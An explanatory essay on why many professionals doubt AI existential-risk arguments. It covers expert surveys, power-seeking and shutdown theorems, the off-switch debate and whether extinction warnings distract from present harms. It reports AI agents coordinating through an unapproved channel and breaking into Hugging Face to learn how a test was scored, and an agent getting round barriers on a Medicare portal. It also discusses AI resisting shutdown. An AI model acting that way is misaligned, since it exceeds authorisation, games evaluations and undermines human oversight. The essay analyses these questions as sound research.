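The Delphi experts gave some of the highest probabilities even though they looked only five years ahead, partly because their definition of a catastrophe was easier to meet. A loss of $100 billion could happen in an afternoon. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and the median AI specialist put the chance of one caused by AI by 2030 at 0.35%. To kill 800 million people, an AI, or somebody using one, would have to do far more than any system has done so far. The definition may not explain the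 whole gap, because the Delphi experts were different people and answered three years later, after rapid progress in AI.

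## Why many professionals call these scenarios speculative

Polls of executives and officials show how many people worry about AI but seldom why others don't. Field designed his 2025 survey of AI experts to find out. He started with 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. With the help of a language model, Field picked out the most common objections and turned them into nine agreement questions.

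About two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme he took part in. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, then each group's average score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It leaves out a statement about whether AI systems might have welfare.

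| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
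| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all sevenths (1.29 is 9 divided by 7, rounded), so they probably come from only seven people. Even so, the contrast over the off switch is striking. If there were seven, their scores add up to 9, which means nobody gave more than 3 and none of them agreed that people can always turn AI off.

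The groups were much closer on self-preservation. About half of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and the three groups' averages differed by less than 0.4. The safety researchers therefore disagreed with their colleagues more about whether people could still stop a system with such a drive than about whether the drive would appear.

### Whether doubt comes from unfamiliarity

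Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. He writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. But his results show that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, leaving about 16% who knew a little.

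Experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. In Field's survey, some experts knew of "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those experts, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know the concept.

Some professionals may doubt these scenarios because they know little about them. A researcher who knows of dangerous AI only from films will probably dismiss the idea. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to study the subject. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy has little reason to learn the vocabulary, just as a doctor who considers homeopathy nonsense has little reason to learn how to prepare the remedies. In either case, people who know more about the subject would tend to be more worried about it.

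The pattern is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge account for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared). Some of the pattern may be due to the safety researchers. If about 20 respondents knew about scalable oversight, the 15% of them who agreed about the off switch were three people. None of the seven safety researchers agreed, so if all seven were among the 20, the three came from the other 13, a share of 23%.

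Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge but were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence".

Field also ran a small experiment, in which he randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and then repeated the nine questions. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If ignorance causes doubt, the warnings should have reduced it. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The test was weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

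The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics are better evidence on whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates, so unfamiliarity can't explain their views, though it may explain why some other experts are unconcerned. A stronger experiment would be to pay a random half of a group of sceptical researchers to take a course lasting several weeks, then compare their views with those of the other half.

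AI researchers also have a professional reason to dislike speculation. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) explains that the field lost credibility in several "winters" after promising too much. Researchers learned to avoid predictions and left them to philosophers such as Bostrom. Many in machine learning even avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". This caution helped the field's reputation, but a norm about what respectable scientists say is not evidence about what will happen.

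### AI as a tool

The engineers in Field's survey were the most inclined to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. One respondent wrote that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". On this view, an AI would have no motive to turn against people, so the fear that it will is misplaced.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes AI differently. He says the field's central technical concept is the agent, "an entity that perceives and acts". A thermostat is an agent by this definition, so being an agent doesn't make a system dangerous. But a thermostat also shows that a system can work towards an outcome without any inner motivation. Safety depends on how far a system will go to reach an outcome when something is in the way.

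An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. A large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

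The incident shows that AI systems under test can work together to take serious action that nobody authorised, but it doesn't show a path to extinction. Trying to learn how a test is scored is very different from trying to control humanity, and breaking into one company requires far less ability than defeating everyone who might resist.

Still, it is hard to call these agents tools in the reassuring sense, because a tool such as a calculator doesn't look for a way around its user's instructions. Keep The Future Human, a campaign essay, argues that "Tool AI" could provide almost everything people want without AGI. That makes the tool view a proposal about what companies should build, and it already looks doubtful as a prediction of what they will build.

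### Goals without a bid for power

A better objection accepts that AI systems will have goals but denies that they will seize power to reach them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- power would help agents achieve many different goals
- many agents will therefore pursue power
- they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control

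Thorstad, a philosopher, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI system might find power useful but have other aims that outweigh it. The case for existential risk requires that AI systems would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he argues that its defenders have mostly supported the weaker claim that power would be useful to them.

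An AI system can be misaligned but harmless, as it would be if it slightly overvalued people drinking green tea. To threaten humanity, it would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss to get it.

Russell has imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives. He argues that systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge understand what people mean, unlike the simple game-playing agents in many well-known examples of misalignment.

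But GPT-4o's answer shows only that it could identify what was right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong, but they still did it. AAAI also describes current alignment methods as "extremely brittle". Thorstad could fairly reply that a break-in is far from a catastrophe, so his third claim is still unproven.

#### A theorem about shutdown

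Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves three others open. If the four outcomes have different values, there are 24 ways to assign those values. Shutdown has the highest value in only six of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 18. If staying on left 99 outcomes open, shutdown would be best in only 1% of arrangements. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they will also accumulate resources at others' expense.

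Thorstad objects that a share of arrangements isn't a probability. Suppose a man meets an old lady and can help her cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He would most want to help her in only a quarter of the possible arrangements of his values, but nobody would conclude that he has a 75% chance of committing a crime. His upbringing didn't produce his values at random, and training doesn't produce an AI's values at random either.

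He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the same mathematics implies that most agents would choose to go there. Either engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power. No current system has such a chance, so good behaviour today may be weak evidence of how systems that do would behave.

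Thorstad is confident that better systems learn better values. Developers could test this by giving increasingly capable systems realistic opportunities to gain something by exceeding their limits. His confidence would look justified if the more capable systems took fewer of these opportunities, but the worry about power would be harder to dismiss if they took more.

### Whether present methods can reach AGI

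In the AAAI panel's survey of 475 AI researchers (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*), 76% thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI (TechSpot, *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*). This is the most quoted figure in support of scepticism. Academics made up 67% of the respondents and company staff 19% (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

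The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents. People taking the AAAI survey could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are consistent with a group of 160 people. If about as many people answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be roughly 120 researchers who had chosen the topic.

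The survey question was about scaling current approaches, so it doesn't show how many researchers think AGI is far away. A researcher could consider scaling unlikely to work and still expect somebody to find a better method within ten years. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about existential risk, criticised the "vast investments in scaling" when he commented on the survey. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the result to language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

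One reason to doubt current methods is that a system that only reads text or watches video can't learn how to act in the world. In its chapter on robots, AAAI argues that such a system also misses the common sense that people never write down. But in the same chapter it says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots that match or exceed human performance. A doctor convinced by this argument should doubt that chatbots alone will become AGI, but can still think AGI is possible.

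Some sceptics went further and argued that progress was already slowing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* claimed in 2025 that language models showed no sign of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023. METR's measurements contradict this, at least for the work it tests, which is mostly software. METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, but even a 20% reduction would leave GPT-5's figure at almost 50 times GPT-4's.

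By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that level unreliable because its tasks are too short. The AAAI respondents had not seen any of these 2026 results.

An AI system with a 50% success rate on a task is still unreliable, and software tasks with a clear result are easier to train for than most professional work. So it is still reasonable to doubt that current methods will produce AGI, but not to say that they have stopped improving. The best test will be whether AI systems can manage projects that take people months, with vague goals and little feedback.

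### Switching a dangerous system off

When asked in 2016 about the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He suggested that they would then turn the computers off.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the argument that people would have several chances to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. They would first have to build it, keep it supplied with energy and chips, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to turn it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people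 alive, because it would need them to maintain its hardware, much as people need plants for oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would be much use once a superintelligence exists, because it would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion and could talk somebody into giving it what it needed. This argument is good if superintelligence arrives suddenly. But if AI improves gradually, people will first deal with systems that misbehave but are still easy to stop, and can learn from them. Much of the disagreement about the off switch is therefore about how quickly AI will improve.

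Two incidents partly answer Schmidt's question about noticing: people noticed both, but only after the event. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI worked out that they were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI took about two months to notice the incident involving the Australian Medicare portal. A system that was trying to hide would presumably take longer to catch.

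People might also notice a problem with an AI system but hesitate to switch it off. Suppose a hospital runs its prescriptions, rotas and patient monitoring on one AI system, and its managers are warned that the system may be unsafe. Switching it off would certainly endanger patients that night, while the danger of leaving it on is uncertain, so the managers might well wait.

Some critics reply that AI is dangerous only when combined with human carelessness, malice or hype, so society should work on those instead of planning for superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would prevent many serious harms. But if every mistake counts as a human failing, including laboratories' failure to coordinate, the claim is true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do about AI.

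Schmidt seems to have changed his mind. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2023 he called AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. An off switch offers little protection against misuse, since the person controlling the system wants it to stay on. For systems that act on their own, companies could run drills, telling agents to avoid detection and then measuring how long it takes to find and stop them.

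### No past cases to count

Doctors usually estimate a risk by counting. If 3 in 1,000 patients had a stroke after an operation, a surgeon can tell the next patient that the risk is about 0.3%. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI this way. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (Noy and Uher, 2022) compares misaligned AI with solar storms, super-volcanoes and pandemics, and finds that historical data can help assess all of these risks except misaligned AI.

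The lack of cases doesn't mean that the risk is low. When none of n patients has had a side effect, doctors use the rule that its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% after 300 patients. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so n is zero and the rule sets no upper limit, which leaves the record so far equally compatible with a tiny risk and a huge one.

Even a long record can leave a lot of uncertainty about how likely a rare event is. Scientists often describe a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 as a 1-in-100-year event, or a chance of nearly 10% per decade. Noy and Uher cite another estimate of between 0.46% and 1.88% per decade, which is less than a fifth as high.

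The economists Noy and Uher still conclude that AI is probably the greatest of the four risks. But their conclusion relies mainly on experts' opinions, so it gives sceptics who doubt those opinions for lack of data no new reason to accept them.

When doctors can't wait for an outcome, they often measure something that tends to come before it, such as high blood pressure before a stroke. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face can be used in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes harmful tendencies, opportunity and capability among its conditions for a real loss of control. The attack is small-scale evidence about the first two. It shows much less about capability, because escaping from a test is far easier than permanently escaping human control.

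Indirect measures can mislead. Cardiologists learned this in the late 1980s, when a large trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks increased deaths. Counts of small AI incidents could likewise understate or overstate the risk of a large one. Companies might fix the faults that cause small incidents without making a large one less likely, or small incidents might become common and never lead to anything worse. Consistent counts of incidents and of agents in use over several years would at least show whether incidents per agent were increasing.

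### Probabilities as guesses

Many people who worry about AI accept that their probabilities are guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), then divides the risk into four components. It offers only "rough numerical guesses" for the components, chosen to be consistent with the experts' totals. The breakdown illustrates what each expert might believe, but it can't show whose estimate is right.

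Sceptics also have to guess. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Calling a claim unlikely is different from calling it speculative. If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too weak to support "very unlikely" without a further argument. Mitchell argues that a superintelligent system would care about human values, but that is also a prediction about a machine nobody has built.

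A rough guess can be good enough for some decisions. A doctor who can't tell whether a patient's chance of a blood clot is 2% or 20% will still order a scan, because a scan is cheap and a missed clot can kill, but she wouldn't operate on the same evidence. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether the risk from AI is 1% or 30% could support research into controlling it, but would need a better estimate before supporting a permanent ban on AGI.

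Noy and Uher discuss a further difficulty, which the economist Martin Weitzman identified. How much weight extreme disasters deserve depends on whether their probability falls faster than their damage rises. If a disaster with ten times as many deaths is always five times less likely, the expected number of deaths doubles with each tenfold increase in size, so the worst disasters matter most. If it is twenty times less likely, the expected number halves, and the smaller disasters matter most. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI.

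The severity of a catastrophe is a reason not to ignore a small probability of it, but the same reasoning lets anyone invent a disaster terrible enough to outweigh every other concern, however weak the evidence for it. Better estimates would have to come from forecasts that people can check within a few years, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters' accuracy on such questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about extinction.

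### Whether the warnings serve the industry

Some critics distrust the warnings because of who gives them. According to AAAI, some researchers suspect that companies emphasise extreme dangers to make their products seem more important and to draw attention away from harm they already cause. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. AAAI's panel replies that it is reasonable to wonder whether a company benefits from saying its technology will end humanity.

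Swoboda and colleagues tested several versions of the charge that warnings of extinction serve the AI industry's interests. One version is that the warnings attract investment. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Another version is that the warnings let executives dominate policy debates. Swoboda and colleagues answer that executives do this in many industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. A company that wanted the public to be afraid would also have little reason to stop its staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, yet OpenAI whistleblowers cited in the paper alleged in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to do so.

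These replies don't clear the industry completely. A company could exaggerate distant dangers to investors and hide current ones from regulators, since the two audiences want to hear different things. It might also welcome safety rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

People on the other side of the debate have interests too. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Thorstad reports that the institute received more than $600 million in 2024 to address that risk.

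The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit many of the people who give the warnings. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction included many academics with nothing to sell. Internal documents eventually revealed what tobacco executives believed, and AI companies' documents could similarly show whether executives believed their own warnings, but not whether the warnings were true. A drug company may publicise a rival product's side effects for purely selfish reasons, but doctors still have to find out whether that product is safe.

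## Whether concern for distant risks competes with concern for present harms

Even sincere warnings about extinction could do damage if they draw attention and money away from people AI is already harming. Critics who make this argument usually contrast "long-term" risks with "near-term" ones, but many risks don't fit either label.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels combine four separate questions:

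- **Capabilities:** does the harm come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts:** do the effects arrive soon or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do people understand the harm well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

The table places four medical examples on the range of answers to each question. The biased oximeter algorithm overestimates blood oxygen in patients with dark skin, so staff treat them too late.

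| Example | AI it requires | When the harm comes | Certainty | Possible extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased oximeter algorithm | Today's | Now | High, since staff can compare readings with blood tests | Injury or death of individual patients |
| Loss of clinical skill | Today's | Over years or decades | Moderate | Worse care across a health system |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Today's or somewhat better | Possibly within years | Low | Millions of deaths, perhaps extinction |
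| Loss of control to a superintelligence | Far beyond today's | Unknown | Very low | Extinction |

Only the oximeter and the superintelligence fit the usual labels. Loss of skill is a slow effect of AI that hospitals already use, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect slow effects of existing AI. An AI-assisted pandemic is speculative and extreme, but it might not be distant. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system built to design medicines generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. Chemicals don't spread from person to person, so this is only indirect evidence about pandemics, but the system was already in use in 2022.

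Even the oximeter's place in the table could change, because if a hospital trained its next system on the faulty readings, the bias could outlast the device by decades.

People who rely on the two labels may argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that such AI was no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument for the danger never assumed it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

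### The charge of distraction

The best-known argument that concern for distant AI risks competes with concern for present harms is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Nature* also argued that such talk encourages countries to race each other, benefits technology companies and shuts other people out of the debate about regulation.

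Bioethicists have made a similar case to a medical audience. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) write that predicting catastrophe "sells too well" and makes present harms look trifling. They add that these predictions steer investors towards philosophers who study existential threats. As evidence, they quote a statement that many longtermists consider AI a priority, but this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias.

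Other critics worry that concern for distant risks will distract officials from present harms. Writers in Scientific American accuse AI companies of producing research that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A House of Lords committee took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but it did not rule out catastrophe.

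The charge is most convincing when it concerns limited resources. Suppose a health regulator has ten inspectors for hospital software and, after a year of headlines about extinction, moves two of them to a new unit for advanced AI. Inspections of hospital software fall by a fifth, even if everyone at the regulator cares about biased oximeters as much as before.

### Whether the same oversight can serve both

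Price replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that good regulation has to deal with both. Decisions made now also limit the choices available later. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argues that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical piece by AI researchers in Noema, also argues that concentrating on present concerns such as military misuse would counter longer-term existential risks.

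Some rules could address both present harms and distant risks. If developers had to give independent testers access to their systems, keep records of what those systems did and report incidents quickly, regulators would be more likely to discover a biased oximeter. They would also have heard sooner about the OpenAI agent that got round the barriers on Australia's Medicare portal.

Other measures help with only one problem. Swoboda and colleagues point out that removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk. Rules that cover only the largest models, in turn, might not address present harms from smaller ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Oximeter software, for example, could be too small for such a law to cover.

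Price's own rule for setting priorities is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He roughly compares this with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that the acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the whole species should be lower still. A 1% chance of extinction would be 100,000 times the aviation figure. This is a good reason for the regulator to assign somebody to advanced AI, but it isn't enough to decide whether to move two inspectors or five.

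Swoboda and colleagues also find few signs that warnings of extinction have distracted people from present harms. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses. Google searches about AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew while the warnings were in the news.

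This evidence suggests that attention to present harms did not collapse, but the warnings may still have diverted some of it. ChatGPT made people more interested in every aspect of AI, so searches about ethics might have grown faster without the warnings. Testing this would require comparing people who saw the warnings with similar people who did not.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

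Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks from AI, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were based on real ones, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the groups' reactions.

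Participants then rated existential risks, benefits, and immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They judged up to three things about each outcome: whether AI was capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how great its impact would be if it happened.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no figure.

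| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are increases, but only the 0.18 in Study 1 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. People who had read about extinction were, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm.

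The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. After correction, its p-value was 0.051, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to dismiss. But the fall did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement in a category instead of one chosen at random. The p-value in Study 3 implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

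Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The ten-year limit may have contributed to the gap in likelihood, because it excluded later catastrophes.

### What the experiments leave open

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make members of the public care much less about present harms. A LessWrong forum post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and cites them as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

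Her caution is justified because the participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

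The participants also answered soon after reading five headlines. Critics worry more about such stories dominating the news for months, and about their effect on ministers, editors and heads of research funds.

The evidence about professionals is indirect. The specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* named disinformation about as often as dangerous capabilities among their top concerns, so as a group they worried about both. But nobody tested whether thinking about one danger reduced their concern about another.

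A small survey from March 2026 suggests that experts may react less to warnings than the public does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. The attendees had chosen to come, and because the survey concentrated on existential risk, it can't show whether they became less worried about anything else.

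Campaigners may have a practical reason to keep talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. If so, such warnings may also be too weak to displace other worries for long. The researchers work for foundations and a campaign agency. They studied how to mobilise people and did not examine whether officials divide their budgets well.

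Researchers could test this directly by having a random half of a group of hospital managers, regulators or research funders read warnings about extinction, then asking the whole group to divide a fixed budget among AI problems and other projects. If those who read the warnings gave less to checking hospital software for bias, the critics would have the evidence they currently lack. If the extra money for advanced AI came from projects unrelated to AI, the warnings would not have harmed work on bias.

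### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh uses this distinction to question the usual assumption in arguments about distraction, that present harms and existential risk are separate problems.

In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a misaligned superintelligence that takes control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

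Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it almost impossible to agree on facts, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Criminals can use hacked household devices to attack power grids. None of this destroys civilisation, but then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust official information. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

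The harms are more dangerous together because each makes the others worse. Suppose a society has five safeguards, such as a reliable power supply and trusted news, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given crisis. If the failures are independent, all five fail in 1 crisis out of 100,000. But if one particular safeguard has to fail first, and its failure raises the chance of each later failure to 50%, all five fail in about 1 crisis out of 160 (0.1 × 0.5⁴). These numbers are invented, but they show why judging each harm separately can make the total risk look far too small.

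Doctors see this pattern in frail patients. An elderly man may live for years with heart failure, weak kidneys and poor nutrition, then die of an infection that a healthier person would hardly notice. The infection is the immediate cause of death, but his doctor would not call the other conditions a distraction from it.

A professional who worries only about present harms could therefore accept the accumulative argument and reject the decisive one. She only has to think that harms she already sees, such as disinformation and dependence on fragile software, could get worse and reinforce one another. She doesn't have to believe that anyone will build AGI, that an AI will resist being switched off, or that intelligent machines tend to seek power. Many of the doctors who report concerns about privacy, error and loss of skill already accept some parts of the accumulative argument. The analysis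 in BMJ Global Health also listed surveillance, weapons and unemployment alongside AGI, although it presented them as separate threats.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that present AI could magnify other existential risks. For example, disinformation that discourages vaccination could make an engineered pandemic deadlier. Someone could accept this without believing that AI's smaller harms would end civilisation by themselves.

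#### Whether the collapse would be permanent

The weakest step in the accumulative argument is the last, from collapse to existential catastrophe. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic also showed that societies can recover from a shock that reaches almost every country. An accumulative catastrophe counts as existential only if societies never recover, and the 2040 scenario ends too early to show whether they do.

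Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to predict the result. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it is closer to how the world works. But a realistic description may not be testable, and she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie. She proposes computer simulations and monitoring for early signs of instability. Until researchers have done that work, the accumulative argument has much the same problem as the decisive one, since there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of the catastrophe it describes.

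#### What each argument implies for oversight

Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. To guard against an accumulative one, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A health regulator would be part of that network, so its inspectors could reduce existential risk by doing their ordinary work well.

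This doesn't remove the need to choose, because both kinds of oversight cost money. It also doesn't make every present harm existential, as Kasirzadeh acknowledges. Widespread dependence on a single AI system could leave hospitals helpless in a crisis, but a biased oximeter would injure patients and probably not make civilisation more likely to collapse. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who believes we should help the worst off first may choose to work on problems like this however the debate about extinction turns out.
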